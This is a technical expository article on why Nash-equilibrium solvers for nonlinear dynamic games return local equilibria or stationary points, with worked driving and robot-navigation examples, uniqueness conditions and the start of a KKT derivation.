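# Why Nash-equilibrium solvers for nonlinear dynamic games stop at local equilibria

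## Dynamic games and the meaning of local and global equilibrium

A dynamic game models several decision-makers, called players, who steer a shared system over time, each trying to keep their own cost low. Economists use dynamic games to study pricing, resource extraction and pollution control, and engineers use them for traffic, power grids and robots that move among people. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Outside a few special classes of game, there is no known formula for the equilibrium, so people compute it with algorithms. When the system responds nonlinearly to the players, the usual algorithms may stop at strategies where no player can gain from a small change but some player could gain from a large one, or at strategies that are not an equilibrium at all.

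### The model

Picture two cars approaching a crossing on different roads. The state of the system is the list of numbers that, together with what the drivers do, determines what happens next: each car's position, heading and speed. The controls are steering and acceleration. Cut the next few seconds into $K$ stages, and write $x_k$ for the state at stage $k$ and $u_k^i$ for the control of player $i$ at that stage. With $N$ players, the dynamics are a rule for getting from one state to the next:

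$$x_{k+1}=f_k(x_k,u_k^1,\dots,u_k^N),\qquad k=0,\dots,K-1.$$

The number of stages $K$ is the horizon. Player $i$ pays a running cost $g_k^i$ at every stage and a final cost $h^i$ at the end:

$$J^i=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k^i(x_k,u_k^1,\dots,u_k^N)+h^i(x_K).$$

A driver's running cost might add up penalties for leaving the lane, straying from a preferred speed, steering harshly and coming too close to the other car. The last penalty turns two separate driving problems into a game because it depends on the positions of both cars.

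Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, solved a game of this kind with two cars and a pedestrian. The state has 14 components, five for each car and four for the pedestrian, and the game lasts five seconds, divided into 50 stages. The dynamics are nonlinear because a car's velocity depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. The paper states the problem in continuous time, as a differential game, with a differential equation in place of the stage-by-stage rule and an integral in place of the sum.

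### Fixed plans and rules

An open-loop strategy is a sequence of controls that a player fixes at the start and follows regardless of what happens later. A feedback strategy is a rule that gives the player's control as a function of time and the current state. *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (Hungerländer, 2008) distinguishes the two by what the player knows, which is only the initial state in the open-loop case and the current state in the feedback case.

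The choice between them changes the equilibrium, as a small example shows. Suppose the two cars are due to occupy the crossing together for one second. Driver A acts first and removes $a$ seconds of the overlap by speeding up. Driver B acts second and removes $b$ seconds by braking. Each driver wants to minimize the square of their own effort plus the square of the remaining overlap, so A minimizes $a^2+(1-a-b)^2$ and B minimizes $b^2+(1-a-b)^2$.

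If both drivers commit to a number in advance, each does best to remove half of what the other leaves. The only pair that satisfies both conditions is $a=b=1/3$, and each driver's cost is $2/9$, or about 0.22. If B instead responds to the overlap it actually finds, its best rule is to remove half of it. A can count on B to remove half of whatever A leaves, so A does less and settles at $a=1/5$, after which B removes $2/5$. A's cost falls to 0.20 and B's rises to 0.32.

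Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games*, explain why open-loop and feedback equilibria differ. If one player deviates from a feedback profile, the state changes and the other players' controls change in response, whereas in an open-loop profile their controls stay fixed. The gap between the two equilibria therefore depends on how strongly the players' states interact. Cohen and Jian study games in which each player's controls affect only that player's own state, and find that the two equilibria produce identical behaviour if no player's cost contains cross terms between different players' states. For weak departures from that case, they bound the mean-square gap by a constant times $N^3\varepsilon^2$, where $N$ is the number of players and $\varepsilon$ measures the size of the departure.

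Open-loop and feedback equilibria also follow the same trajectory in two-player zero-sum games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, whenever each equilibrium is unique. *More Information is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2025) recalls this known result and notes that the two equilibria often diverge greatly in games that are not zero-sum.

### Nash equilibrium, global and local

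Write $\gamma^i$ for a strategy of player $i$, of either type, and $\gamma^{-i}$ for everyone else's. A profile $\gamma^*$ is a global Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

$$J^i(\gamma^{i*},\gamma^{-i*})\le J^i(\gamma^i,\gamma^{-i*})\quad\text{for every strategy }\gamma^i\text{ open to that player.}$$

The inequality means that each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. It only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, so two players might still gain by changing theirs together.

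For feedback strategies this is not quite enough, because a rule also covers states that play never reaches. In the overlap game B could adopt the rule "remove half a second, less whatever A has removed". Anything A removes then reduces B's share by the same amount, so A removes nothing and B removes half a second. Neither driver can gain by deviating from the given start. But if A had removed half a second, the rule would have B remove nothing, even though removing a quarter would cost B less. Varying how steeply B's rule responds gives a continuum of such equilibria, most of which rely on responses that B would not want to carry out. *Properties of Nash Solutions of a Two-Stage Nonzero-Sum Game* derives uncountably many Nash equilibria of this general kind for a two-player, two-stage game with quadratic costs. The usual definition of a *feedback Nash equilibrium*, given by Huang, Yang and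 colleagues (2025) in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, excludes them by requiring that no player can gain by deviating from any stage onwards, whatever state play has reached. In the overlap game only the outcome with $a=1/5$ meets this requirement.

The local version requires the same inequality to hold over a smaller set of deviations. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) defines a profile as a local Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy has some neighbourhood, however small, in which no alternative improves that player's objective. This definition is useful in practice because derivatives at a single point can be enough to establish a local equilibrium, whereas Ratliff and colleagues regard checking the global inequality on a non-convex strategy space as generally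 intractable.

Being a stationary point is a weaker condition than being a local equilibrium. Di and Lamperski (2019), in *Newton's Method and Differential Dynamic Programming for Unconstrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, use the term for a set of control sequences at which the derivative of each player's cost with respect to that player's own controls is zero. Every local open-loop equilibrium of an unconstrained smooth game is a stationary point, but a stationary point may not be an equilibrium, because the derivative is also zero at a maximum. Di and Lamperski (2020), in *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, therefore call for a separate check that each player's controls are a local minimum of that player's cost.

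### What "trapped in a local equilibrium" can mean

*Evolutionary Algorithms for Computing Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Rezaee, 2026) argues that classical methods can fail to reach "the true global Nash equilibrium" and proposes evolutionary search as less likely to get trapped in local ones. This criticism has merit, but failing to reach the global equilibrium can describe three situations that need different remedies.

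A one-stage game can have two local equilibria. Suppose driver A approaches a parked van and chooses a sideways offset $u$, with cost $3u^4+4u^3-12u^2$. The cost can be negative because only differences in cost matter. Driver B follows behind and chooses an offset $w$, with cost $(w-u)^2$, so B's best response is always to copy A. The derivative of A's cost is $12u(u-1)(u+2)$, so the game has three stationary points $(u,w)$, which are $(0,0)$ and the two local equilibria $(1,1)$ and $(-2,-2)$.

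At $(0,0)$, driver A is heading straight for the van. A's cost is at a local maximum, so any small swerve to either side lowers it. An algorithm that returns this point has found **a stationary point that is neither a local nor a global equilibrium**.

At $(1,1)$, driver A passes on one side at a cost of $-5$. A can lower this cost only by moving more than 1.6 units, across the hump, to an offset below roughly $-0.61$. An offset of $-2$ lowers it to $-32$. So $(1,1)$ is a local equilibrium but not a global one, and A's deviation gain, the most A could reduce its cost by switching to a best response, is 27. The only global Nash equilibrium in this game is $(-2,-2)$, so an algorithm that returns $(1,1)$ can fairly be called trapped.

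In the remaining situation, the game has **several global equilibria** and the solver returns one of them. Suppose that at the crossing each player prefers going first to yielding, and yielding to a collision. Then A going while B yields is a global Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and so is B going while A yields. An algorithm that returns either one has solved the problem, even if the user hoped for the other, and its answer will pass any test of one-sided deviations.

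Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found something like this when they simulated three people swapping places in a narrow hallway. They started their solver from 500 random initial strategies, and nearly all the runs ended in one of three clusters of trajectories, which differed in who made room for whom. The clusters may be three equilibria, but the clustering alone does not show this, because they warn that their solver's end points need not even be local equilibria of the original game.

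A Nash equilibrium is global if no player can lower their own cost by any unilateral deviation, however large. A game may have no global equilibria, one or infinitely many, and some may be better for every player than others. This differs from minimising a single function, where all global minima have the same value and it hardly matters which one an algorithm finds. The phrase "the true global Nash equilibrium" is therefore misleading. Ratliff and colleagues give a game in which the players' costs are $u_1^2/2-u_1u_2$ and $u_2^2/2-u_1u_2$. Each player's best response is to match the other, so every point with $u_1=u_2=q$ is a global Nash equilibrium. Each player's cost there is $-q^2/2$, so for any equilibrium, both players would prefer another with a larger $|q|$.

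At the crossing, the drivers disagree instead, each preferring the equilibrium in which they go first. A game's only equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than another profile. In the open-loop overlap game, each driver's loss is about 0.22 at the equilibrium but would be 0.20 if both removed 0.4 seconds. That profile is not an equilibrium because either driver could then slightly reduce their own loss by removing less.

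### The linear-quadratic game

The classical methods grew up around one class of game in which most of these troubles disappear. A linear-quadratic game has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Janani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, write it out with additional linear cost terms. Without those terms it is

$$x_{k+1}=A_kx_k+\sum_j B_k^j u_k^j,\qquad g_k^i=x_k^\top Q_k^i x_k+\sum_j (u_k^j)^\top R_k^{ij}u_k^j .$$

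The matrices $R_k^{ii}$ are positive definite, so any nonzero control adds to a player's own cost. The matrices $Q_k^i$ and $R_k^{ij}$ are positive semidefinite, so no term in the cost is negative. The overlap game belongs to this class. When the other players' control sequences are fixed, each player's cost is strictly convex in its own controls and has a single minimum. Stationary points, local equilibria and global equilibria therefore coincide for open-loop strategies. With nonlinear dynamics, the cost may no longer be convex.

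The feedback equilibrium comes from working backwards. At each stage player $i$'s cost from there on, the value function, is a quadratic form with some matrix $P_k^i$, and the equilibrium rule is linear, $u_k^i=-K_k^ix_k$. Dropping the stage index on the game's own matrices, and writing $R^i$ for $R^{ii}$, the gains $K_k^i$ solve one set of linear equations per player:

$$R^iK_k^i+\sum_j (B^i)^\top P_{k+1}^iB^jK_k^j=(B^i)^\top P_{k+1}^iA .$$

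The finite-horizon game has a unique feedback equilibrium if and only if these equations, stacked for all players, have exactly one solution at every stage. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives this condition in its main text, but its abstract calls the equilibrium unique without mentioning it, as papers often do. Over an infinite horizon, there can be several equilibria even when the condition holds. For continuous time, *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games* more carefully calls the equilibrium "generically unique".

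The condition matters because definite cost matrices guarantee a unique solution with one player but not with several, as Huang and colleagues point out. Consider a single stage with state $(p,q)$. Player 1 adds $u$ to the first component and player 2 adds $v$ to the second, giving $y=p+u$ and $z=q+v$. Player 1 minimizes $u^2+(y+2z)^2$ and player 2 minimizes $v^2+(2y+z)^2$. Each player has exactly one best response to the other's choice. But player 1's optimality condition is $2u+2v=-(p+2q)$ and player 2's is $2u+2v=-(2p+q)$. The game has no equilibrium if $p\neq q$, because the two conditions contradict each other, and infinitely many if $p=q$.

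Salizzoni and colleagues knew of no conditions on the game's matrices that would rule out such cases in advance. Huang and colleagues have since given explicit sufficient conditions for games with no terminal cost. For other games, one runs the recursion and checks each stage along the way.

In a linear-quadratic game with three players and three stages, Rezaee reports that the dynamic programming solution sometimes fails the Nash test, because one player can lower their cost while the others' strategies stay fixed. This probably happens because the example mixes two types of strategy. Rezaee defines a strategy as a sequence of controls but calls the resulting equilibrium a feedback one, and dynamic programming returns rules. The same effect appears in the overlap game at the feedback outcome, $a=1/5$ and $b=2/5$. If B's number is held fixed instead of B's rule, A can cut their cost from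 0.20 to 0.18 by removing 0.3 seconds. The feedback equilibrium is still valid, because this is a test for open-loop equilibria. Rezaee does not print the game's matrices, so this explanation of the example remains a conjecture, but the failure as described is not evidence that dynamic programming stopped at a local equilibrium.

For games that are not linear-quadratic, the classical methods fall into three families. The first collects every player's first-order optimality conditions, called the KKT conditions when there are constraints, and solves them as one system. The second, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last stage and solves a one-stage game at every state the game might reach. The third, iterative linear-quadratic methods, includes the solver of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. These methods approximate the game as linear-quadratic around the current trajectory, take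 a step towards the equilibrium of that approximation, and repeat until the trajectory stops changing.

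## How nonlinear dynamics create several equilibria

Rezaee lists nonlinear dynamics, nonlinear objectives, many players and many stages as conditions under which classical solvers may reach only a local equilibrium. Nonlinear dynamics alone can cause this. For example, a game with two players, one stage and quadratic costs can have three stationary points when the next state is the square of a control, but only one when the next state equals that control.

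### Why linear dynamics keep a convex cost convex

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Suppose each term of player $i$'s cost is convex in the state and in that player's own control. Hold everyone else's control sequences fixed. With linear dynamics, working through the stages one by one gives the state at stage $k$ as

$$x_k=c_k+\sum_{m<k}M_{k,m}\,u_m^i ,$$

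where $c_k$ collects the effects of the initial state and the other players' controls, and the matrices $M_{k,m}$ come from the dynamics. If player $i$ averages two control sequences $u$ and $u'$, the new trajectory is the average of the two old ones. So for any convex cost $\varphi$ of the state, and any weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\varphi\big(x_k(\theta u+(1-\theta)u')\big)=\varphi\big(\theta x_k(u)+(1-\theta)x_k(u')\big)\le\theta\,\varphi(x_k(u))+(1-\theta)\,\varphi(x_k(u')).$$

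The equality uses the linear dynamics and the inequality uses the convexity of $\varphi$. Summing the stage costs preserves convexity, so player $i$'s total cost is convex in player $i$'s controls.

This convexity makes every local Nash equilibrium global. Suppose a player at a local equilibrium could lower its cost by $s$ with a large change from $u$ to $u'$. By convexity, going only a fraction $t$ of the way would lower the cost by at least $ts$. Arbitrarily small deviations would therefore also lower the cost, which contradicts local equilibrium. The argument requires the intermediate control sequences to be allowed, and it considers one player's deviation at a time. It does not rule out a second equilibrium.

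The argument applies to open-loop strategies. It also applies when a player's opponents use linear feedback rules, as in the linear-quadratic game, because the state remains linear in that player's controls. If the opponents' rules are nonlinear, the player faces a nonlinear system even when the game's dynamics are linear.

When the dynamics are nonlinear, the average of two control sequences no longer produces the average trajectory. For example, a robot that travels one metre per stage in whatever direction it is pointing may need to end the stage 0.8 metres further forward. It can do this by heading about 37 degrees to the left or right. The average of those two headings is straight ahead, which takes it a full metre forward. The squared error in forward position is convex in the position, but as a function of the heading it has two minima with a local maximum between them.

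For a single control $u$ and next state $x=f(u)$, the second derivative of the cost shows where the trouble comes from:

$$\frac{d^2}{du^2}\,\varphi(f(u))=\varphi''(f(u))\,f'(u)^2+\varphi'(f(u))\,f''(u).$$

The first term is never negative if $\varphi$ is convex. The second term is the slope of the cost times the curvature of the dynamics. It is zero for linear dynamics, but for nonlinear dynamics it can be negative and outweigh the first.

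Nonlinear dynamics can make a player's cost nonconvex in its control $u$, depending on the player's objective. Suppose the dynamics are $x=u^2$. If the cost is $x^2$, it equals $u^4$, which is convex. If the cost is $(x-1)^2$, its second derivative with respect to $u$ is $12u^2-4$, which is negative when $u$ lies between about $-0.58$ and $0.58$, so the cost is not convex. Both $u=1$ and $u=-1$ reach the target $x=1$, but the control halfway between them, $u=0$, misses it.

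### A two-player example

Keep the rule $x=u^2$ and add a second player. Player 1 picks $u$ and player 2 picks $v$, with costs

$$J^1=(x-1)^2+0.18(u-1)^2+b(u-v)^2,\qquad J^2=(v-u)^2 .$$

Player 1 wants the state to be 1, has a mild preference for $u$ near 1, and dislikes a mismatch with player 2. The positive number $b$ sets how much the mismatch matters. Player 2 only wants to match player 1.

Player 2's first-order condition is $v=u$. Player 1's is

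$$4u(u^2-1)+0.36(u-1)+2b(u-v)=0 .$$

Setting $v=u$ removes $b$ and leaves $(u-1)(4u^2+4u+0.36)=0$. The solutions are $u=1$, $u=-0.1$ and $u=-0.9$, so the game has three stationary points, which are the same for every $b$. Newton's method can converge to any of them if it starts close enough.

To find out which are equilibria, hold player 2 at a stationary value $v=s$ and let player 1 move to any $u$ at all. Player 2 already pays nothing at each of the three points, so only player 1 could want to leave. Expanding player 1's cost and factoring it gives

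$$J^1(u,s)-J^1(s,s)=(u-s)^2\left[(u+s)^2+2s^2-1.82+b\right].$$

Player 1 gains by moving only where the square bracket is negative. The bracket is smallest at $u=-s$, so the point is a global Nash equilibrium exactly when $b\ge 1.82-2s^2$. For a local equilibrium, only the values of $u$ near $s$ matter. The results are:

| Stationary point | Player 1's cost there | Not an equilibrium | Local equilibrium only | Global equilibrium |
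|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 0 | never | never | every $b>0$ |
| $(-0.9,-0.9)$ | 0.6859 | never | $b<0.2$ | $b\ge 0.2$ |
| $(-0.1,-0.1)$ | 1.1979 | $b\le 1.76$ | $1.76<b<1.80$ | $b\ge 1.80$ |

The point $(1,1)$ needs no formula. Both players pay zero there, and neither cost can be negative.

At $(-0.9,-0.9)$, player 1's best alternative is $u=0.9$, on the other side of the hump. Moving there leaves the state at 0.81, because $(-0.9)^2=0.9^2$. The move lowers the penalty for being away from $u=1$ by 0.648, but it opens a gap of 1.8 between the players, which adds a penalty of $3.24b$. These amounts are equal when $b=0.2$, so player 1 is then indifferent between $-0.9$ and $0.9$.

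If $b$ is below 0.2, player 1 can lower its cost by crossing over. With $b=0.1$, its best move is to $u \approx 0.95$, which reduces the cost from 0.686 to 0.352, a deviation gain of about 0.33. But no move to a $u$ below about 0.58 reduces the cost, so a check of small deviations would miss this improvement.

If $b$ is above 0.2, a player no longer gains by crossing over alone, so $(-0.9,-0.9)$ is a global Nash equilibrium, as $(1,1)$ is. It is a poor one, because player 1's loss would be zero at $(1,1)$ and player 2's is zero at both points, but reaching $(1,1)$ requires both players to move. A solver that returns $(-0.9,-0.9)$ is therefore correct when $b=0.3$ but wrong when $b=0.1$.

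If $x=u$ replaces $x=u^2$ and the costs stay the same, Player 1's cost becomes $1.18(u-1)^2+b(u-v)^2$. The first-order conditions are then $v=u$ and $u=1$, so only the equilibrium $(1,1)$ remains for any $b$. A version of the $x=u^2$ game with many stages has many more than three equilibria.

Substituting the dynamics into player 1's cost gives a quartic in $u$, and a game with linear dynamics and that quartic cost would behave identically. One could therefore attribute the several equilibria to the cost rather than the dynamics. The distinction matters in practice because engineers usually choose the costs but have to accept the dynamics. An engineer who chooses only convex quadratic costs might reasonably expect a well-behaved game, but with nonlinear dynamics the game can still have several equilibria.

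Non-quadratic costs, such as quartic ones, also limit what can be proved about convergence. In *Nash equilibrium seeking for dynamic systems with non-quadratic payoffs*, Frihauf, Krstic and Başar (2013) studied players who observe only their own payoffs and estimate the slopes of those payoffs by adding small oscillations to their actions. Because non-quadratic payoffs allow several isolated equilibria, the paper proves convergence to a given equilibrium only from starting points near it.

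### Conditions for a single equilibrium

When each player's cost is convex in that player's own controls, every local equilibrium is global, but there can still be several. In the squared game with $b > 1.82$, for example, player 1's cost is strictly convex in $u$ for every $v$ despite the nonlinear dynamics, and all three stationary points are global equilibria.

Uniqueness needs a condition on all the players together. The classic one comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Rosen's players maximise payoffs, so the original is about concave functions. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, also give the version for costs. Choose a positive weight $r_i$ for each player, and stack the derivatives of each player's cost with respect to that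 player's own controls:

$$g(u)=\big(r_1\nabla_1J^1(u),\dots,r_N\nabla_NJ^N(u)\big).$$

The condition is that for every two different profiles $u$ and $u'$,

$$(u-u')^\top\big(g(u)-g(u')\big)>0 .$$

The game has at most one Nash equilibrium if some choice of weights satisfies this condition, each player's cost is convex in their own controls, and each player's allowed controls form a convex set independent of the others' choices. Without constraints, this follows because the derivative of each player's cost with respect to their own controls is zero at any equilibrium, so $g=0$ there. Two different equilibria would make the left-hand side zero, contradicting the condition.

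Rosen's condition reduces to strict convexity when there is one player, but with several it also limits how strongly one player's choice can shift another's incentives. Strict convexity for each player separately does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, as the squared game with $b=2$ shows. The claim in the abstract of Rosen's paper that "every strictly concave game" has a unique equilibrium is easy to misread as requiring only that separate condition.

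The linear version of the example passes. Give player 1 weight 1 and player 2 weight $b$, and write $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ for the differences between two profiles. The left-hand side of the condition is then

$$2.36\,(\Delta u)^2+2b\,(\Delta u-\Delta v)^2 ,$$

which is positive unless both differences are zero. With equal weights, the condition fails once $b$ is above about 3.17, although the equilibrium is still unique. A failure with one set of weights therefore proves little. The squared version fails with every set of weights, for every $b$, because $g$ is zero at all three stationary points.

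Linear dynamics do not guarantee that the condition holds either. In a game from Ratliff and colleagues, each player's cost is quadratic and strictly convex in that player's own control, but each player's best response is to match the other, so the game has a continuum of equilibria.

The condition is also stronger than necessary. Altman and colleagues consider two bidders who share a resource in proportion to their bids and pay what they bid. This game has a unique equilibrium. They show that the usual test for Rosen's condition, which checks that a matrix of second derivatives is definite everywhere, fails for every choice of weights. They could not determine whether the condition itself holds.

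Later work applies the same idea, under the name of monotonicity, to whole trajectories. *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* (Cohen and Zitridis, 2026) studies games in which each player controls the velocity of their own state, with random noise added. Each player's cost has a part that depends only on their own state and control, which must be strongly convex in the two together. The rest depends on everyone's states, and its derivatives must satisfy Rosen's inequality with $\ge$ in place of $>$. Under these assumptions and a bound on how fast the derivatives change, the game has exactly one open-loop equilibrium on any finite horizon.

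The proof depends heavily on the form of the dynamics. Cohen and Zitridis collect every player's first-order condition at every time into one operator, which is zero exactly when all the conditions hold. They then compare two control profiles under the same noise. The noise cancels, so the difference between the two trajectories is the integral of the difference between the controls. This lets them turn monotonicity in the states into monotonicity in the controls. A small enough step against the operator then brings any two profiles closer together, so repeating the step leads to a single zero. Because the state is linear in the control apart from a fixed term, each player's cost is convex, and solving the first-order conditions is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium. For nonlinear dynamics, neither the formula for the difference between the trajectories nor the convexity is guaranteed.

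"Turnpike" in the title means that, over long horizons, the equilibrium stays close to a steady regime except near the beginning and the end. The associated infinite-horizon game, in which players care only about their average cost, has more than one equilibrium, although each player's average cost is the same at every equilibrium that Cohen and Zitridis consider.

Some loss of convexity is tolerable if the game is short. *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls* (2026) proves uniqueness, for players who each observe only their own state, under the condition

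$$C_{L,a}-T\,C_g-\tfrac12T^2C_{L,x}>0 .$$

Here $T$ is the horizon, $C_{L,a}$ measures how strongly convex the costs are in the controls, and $C_g$ and $C_{L,x}$ measure how far the final and running costs fall short of monotonicity in the states. If only the running cost falls short, the horizon must be below $\sqrt{2C_{L,a}/C_{L,x}}$, so quadrupling the shortfall halves the permitted horizon. Intuitively, a control has little time to move the state in a short game, so the control's convex cost dominates.

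A large population can also help make the equilibrium unique. *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control* (2025) obtains a unique open-loop equilibrium under a monotonicity condition when there are enough players. A calculation by Cohen and Zitridis suggests why. When each player's cost depends on the distribution of the whole population, a player's own contribution to that distribution could break monotonicity, but its effect shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of players.

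These theorems suit players who are drawn together better than players who must avoid each other. One of Cohen and Zitridis's examples is a cost proportional to the squared distances between players, which is monotone. A collision penalty, by contrast, is highest when two players occupy the same place and falls as either one moves away in any direction, so it is not convex even in one player's position. A strongly convex control cost may compensate for this over a short horizon, but the penalties in traffic games are usually too sharp to rely on that.

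Letting players respond to the state can also make multiple equilibria possible again. Cohen and Zitridis cite an example by Cardaliaguet and Rainer in which players who respond to each other can have many equilibrium payoffs as the population grows, although the limiting game with infinitely many players has one equilibrium. However, *A non-asymptotic approach to monotone stochastic differential games with many players* (2025) shows that open-loop and feedback equilibria are close in monotone games with weakly interacting players.

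In economics, *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) revisits a model that Wirl used in 2007 to study multiple feedback equilibria. Identical polluters benefit from their own emissions, and each suffers damage proportional to the square of a shared stock of pollution. Even among equilibria in which every polluter follows the same rule, the model does not determine which one will occur.

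### Passing on the left or the right

Constraints can create several equilibria even when the dynamics are linear and the costs are convex. Suppose two robots approach each other head-on in a wide corridor. Robot 1 shifts sideways by $u_1$ metres and robot 2 by $u_2$, measured in the same direction. Each robot minimises its own squared shift, and they must end up at least 2 metres apart, so $|u_1-u_2|\ge 2$.

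One solution is $u_1=-1$ and $u_2=1$. If robot 2 stays at 1, robot 1 must choose a shift of at most $-1$ or at least $3$, and $-1$ has the lowest cost. The same reasoning applies to robot 2, so this is a global equilibrium. The mirror image, $u_1=1$ and $u_2=-1$, is another global equilibrium. In the average of the two, both robots drive straight at each other. The allowed profiles form two separate regions, and a convex cost can have a minimum in each.

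Each robot's choice limits what the other may do, so these are generalised Nash equilibria, and there are others. For example, robot 1 could shift by $-0.5$ and robot 2 by $1.5$, since neither could then shift less without violating the constraint. Any other division of the 2 metres is an equilibrium for the same reason. The gap does not cause this part of the multiplicity. Altman and colleagues describe a similar game in which players claim shares of a pie, everyone prefers more, and the claims together may not exceed the whole. The constraint is convex, yet every complete division of the pie is an equilibrium.

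For shared constraints like these, Rosen's uniqueness theorem identifies a single *normalised* equilibrium, at which the players' Lagrange multipliers for the shared constraint are in a fixed ratio. With equal multipliers, the robots split the distance evenly. But the theorem assumes a convex set of allowed profiles, so it cannot be used to choose between left and right.

*MultiNash-PF* (Bhatt, Askari and colleagues, 2024) simulates a richer version of this encounter. Two robots with nonlinear steering dynamics swap places while staying at least 3 metres apart. Each robot's cost is quadratic and depends only on its own trajectory, so the robots interact only through the distance constraint. In one equilibrium both robots yield to their right, and in another both yield to their left. Bhatt and colleagues observe that local convention may decide which one people use. When they place an obstacle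 between the robots, they find six equilibria.

These alternatives can be grouped into **homotopy classes**. Two paths with the same endpoints belong to the same class if one can be continuously deformed into the other without touching an obstacle. For example, a path that goes left around a pillar can be deformed into any other path that goes left around it, provided neither loops around the pillar, but it would have to pass through the pillar to become a path on the right.

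In *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026) label each path by whether it passes each other agent clockwise, counterclockwise or straight. To list the candidates, they treat the other agents as discs fixed at their current positions and account for their movement afterwards. One of their scenarios with five agents has 270 joint combinations.

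Obstacles in traffic move, so paths have to be classified in time as well as space. A car entering a lane with two other cars in it can merge ahead of both, between them or behind both. These manoeuvres might follow the same curve on the road, but they fall into different classes when time is included. *Synchronous Maneuver Searching and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses classes of this kind, and lets paths end anywhere in a region instead of at a single point. It also gives an example of a gap that closes before the car can change lanes, which shows that a class can exist even if the car cannot drive any path in it.

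At a crossing, the classes correspond to which robot goes first. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) computes equilibria for two robots on perpendicular roads, choosing the equilibrium that minimises a weighted sum of their costs. When robot 1's cost had at least half the weight, robot 1 crossed first and robot 2 waited; otherwise the order reversed. The weights only affect which equilibrium is chosen, so both crossing orders are equilibria of the same game.

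A small change to a collision-free path cannot move it into another homotopy class, so a solver that starts with both robots passing on the left and improves their paths in small steps will keep them on the left. If the game only penalises collisions, the solver can switch classes by going through paths that collide, as with the parked van earlier. But the penalty makes those paths worse, so a method that accepts only improvements is still unlikely to switch.

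Engle and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow overtaking manoeuvre. When the initial guess has the rear car staying behind, a local solver returns an equilibrium in which it stays behind. Their own method searches across classes and finds an equilibrium in which the rear car overtakes. This shows that the local solver missed an equilibrium, but not that the one it found is only local, since both could be global.

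The number of classes does not determine the number of equilibria. A class may contain several equilibria, or none if the vehicles cannot perform the manoeuvre or one player would rather switch to another class. The squared game has only one class, because it has no obstacles and every choice of $u$ and $v$ can change continuously into every other, but it has up to three global equilibria.

### Coordination without any dynamics

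Some games would have several equilibria even without the dynamics and the geometry. For example, the earlier crossing, where each driver either goes or yields, has one equilibrium for each order of crossing.

The game can also have a third equilibrium, in which the drivers choose at random. Suppose a driver's cost is 0 for going while the other yields, 1 for yielding while the other goes, 3 if both yield, and 10 if both go. If each driver goes with probability one quarter, both choices have an expected cost of 2.5, so neither driver can do better by changing that probability. Both drivers do worse than the one who yields in either of the other equilibria, and they collide one time in sixteen. An odd total is typical. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) cites Wilson's 1971 theorem that every nondegenerate finite game has an odd number of equilibria, counting those with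 randomisation.

Equilibria like these come from the players' interests, so better handling of nonlinear dynamics will not remove them. Even a planner that always found a global equilibrium would have to choose which one to follow, and the other players would have to choose the same one. When Engle and colleagues had each robot carry out its part of a different equilibrium, the robots collided in most of the cases they tried. They then let every robot observe the others and replan at each step, with each still choosing the equilibrium it preferred, and the robots collided in almost all of the scenarios.

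## What first-order conditions can and cannot tell

Solvers in the first classical family look for a profile where no player's cost changes, to first order, when that player slightly adjusts their own controls. If every player's cost is convex in their own controls, each such profile is an equilibrium. With nonlinear dynamics, the costs may not be convex, and the solver can stop at a profile where one player's cost is higher than at any nearby choice of that player's controls.

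### One system of equations for all the players

Take a single player $i$ and treat everyone else's controls as fixed numbers, as in an open-loop equilibrium. The dynamics act as constraints on this player, so attach a vector of multipliers $\lambda^i_{k+1}$ to the rule for each next state. The players may also share constraints such as a minimum distance between cars. Write these as $q_k(x_k,u_k)\le 0$, where $u_k$ collects all the players' controls at stage $k$, and give them multipliers $\mu^i_k$. Player $i$'s Lagrangian adds all of this to the player's cost:

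$$\mathcal L^i=J^i+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(\lambda^i_{k+1})^\top\big[f_k(x_k,u_k)-x_{k+1}\big]+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(\mu^i_k)^\top q_k(x_k,u_k).$$

The KKT conditions require the derivatives of $\mathcal L^i$ with respect to player $i$'s controls and every state after the first to be zero. They also require the dynamics and the constraints to hold. Each component of $\mu^i_k$ must be nonnegative, and it can be positive only if its constraint is active (holds with equality).

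Without the shared constraints, the derivatives for the states give a recursion that runs backwards from the last stage:

$$\lambda^i_K=\nabla h^i(x_K),\qquad \lambda^i_k=\nabla_x g^i_k+\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda^i_{k+1}.$$

So $\lambda^i_k$ is the rate at which player $i$'s remaining cost would rise if the state at stage $k$ increased and nobody changed their controls. The derivative for the control then balances the immediate cost of the control against its effect on the next state:

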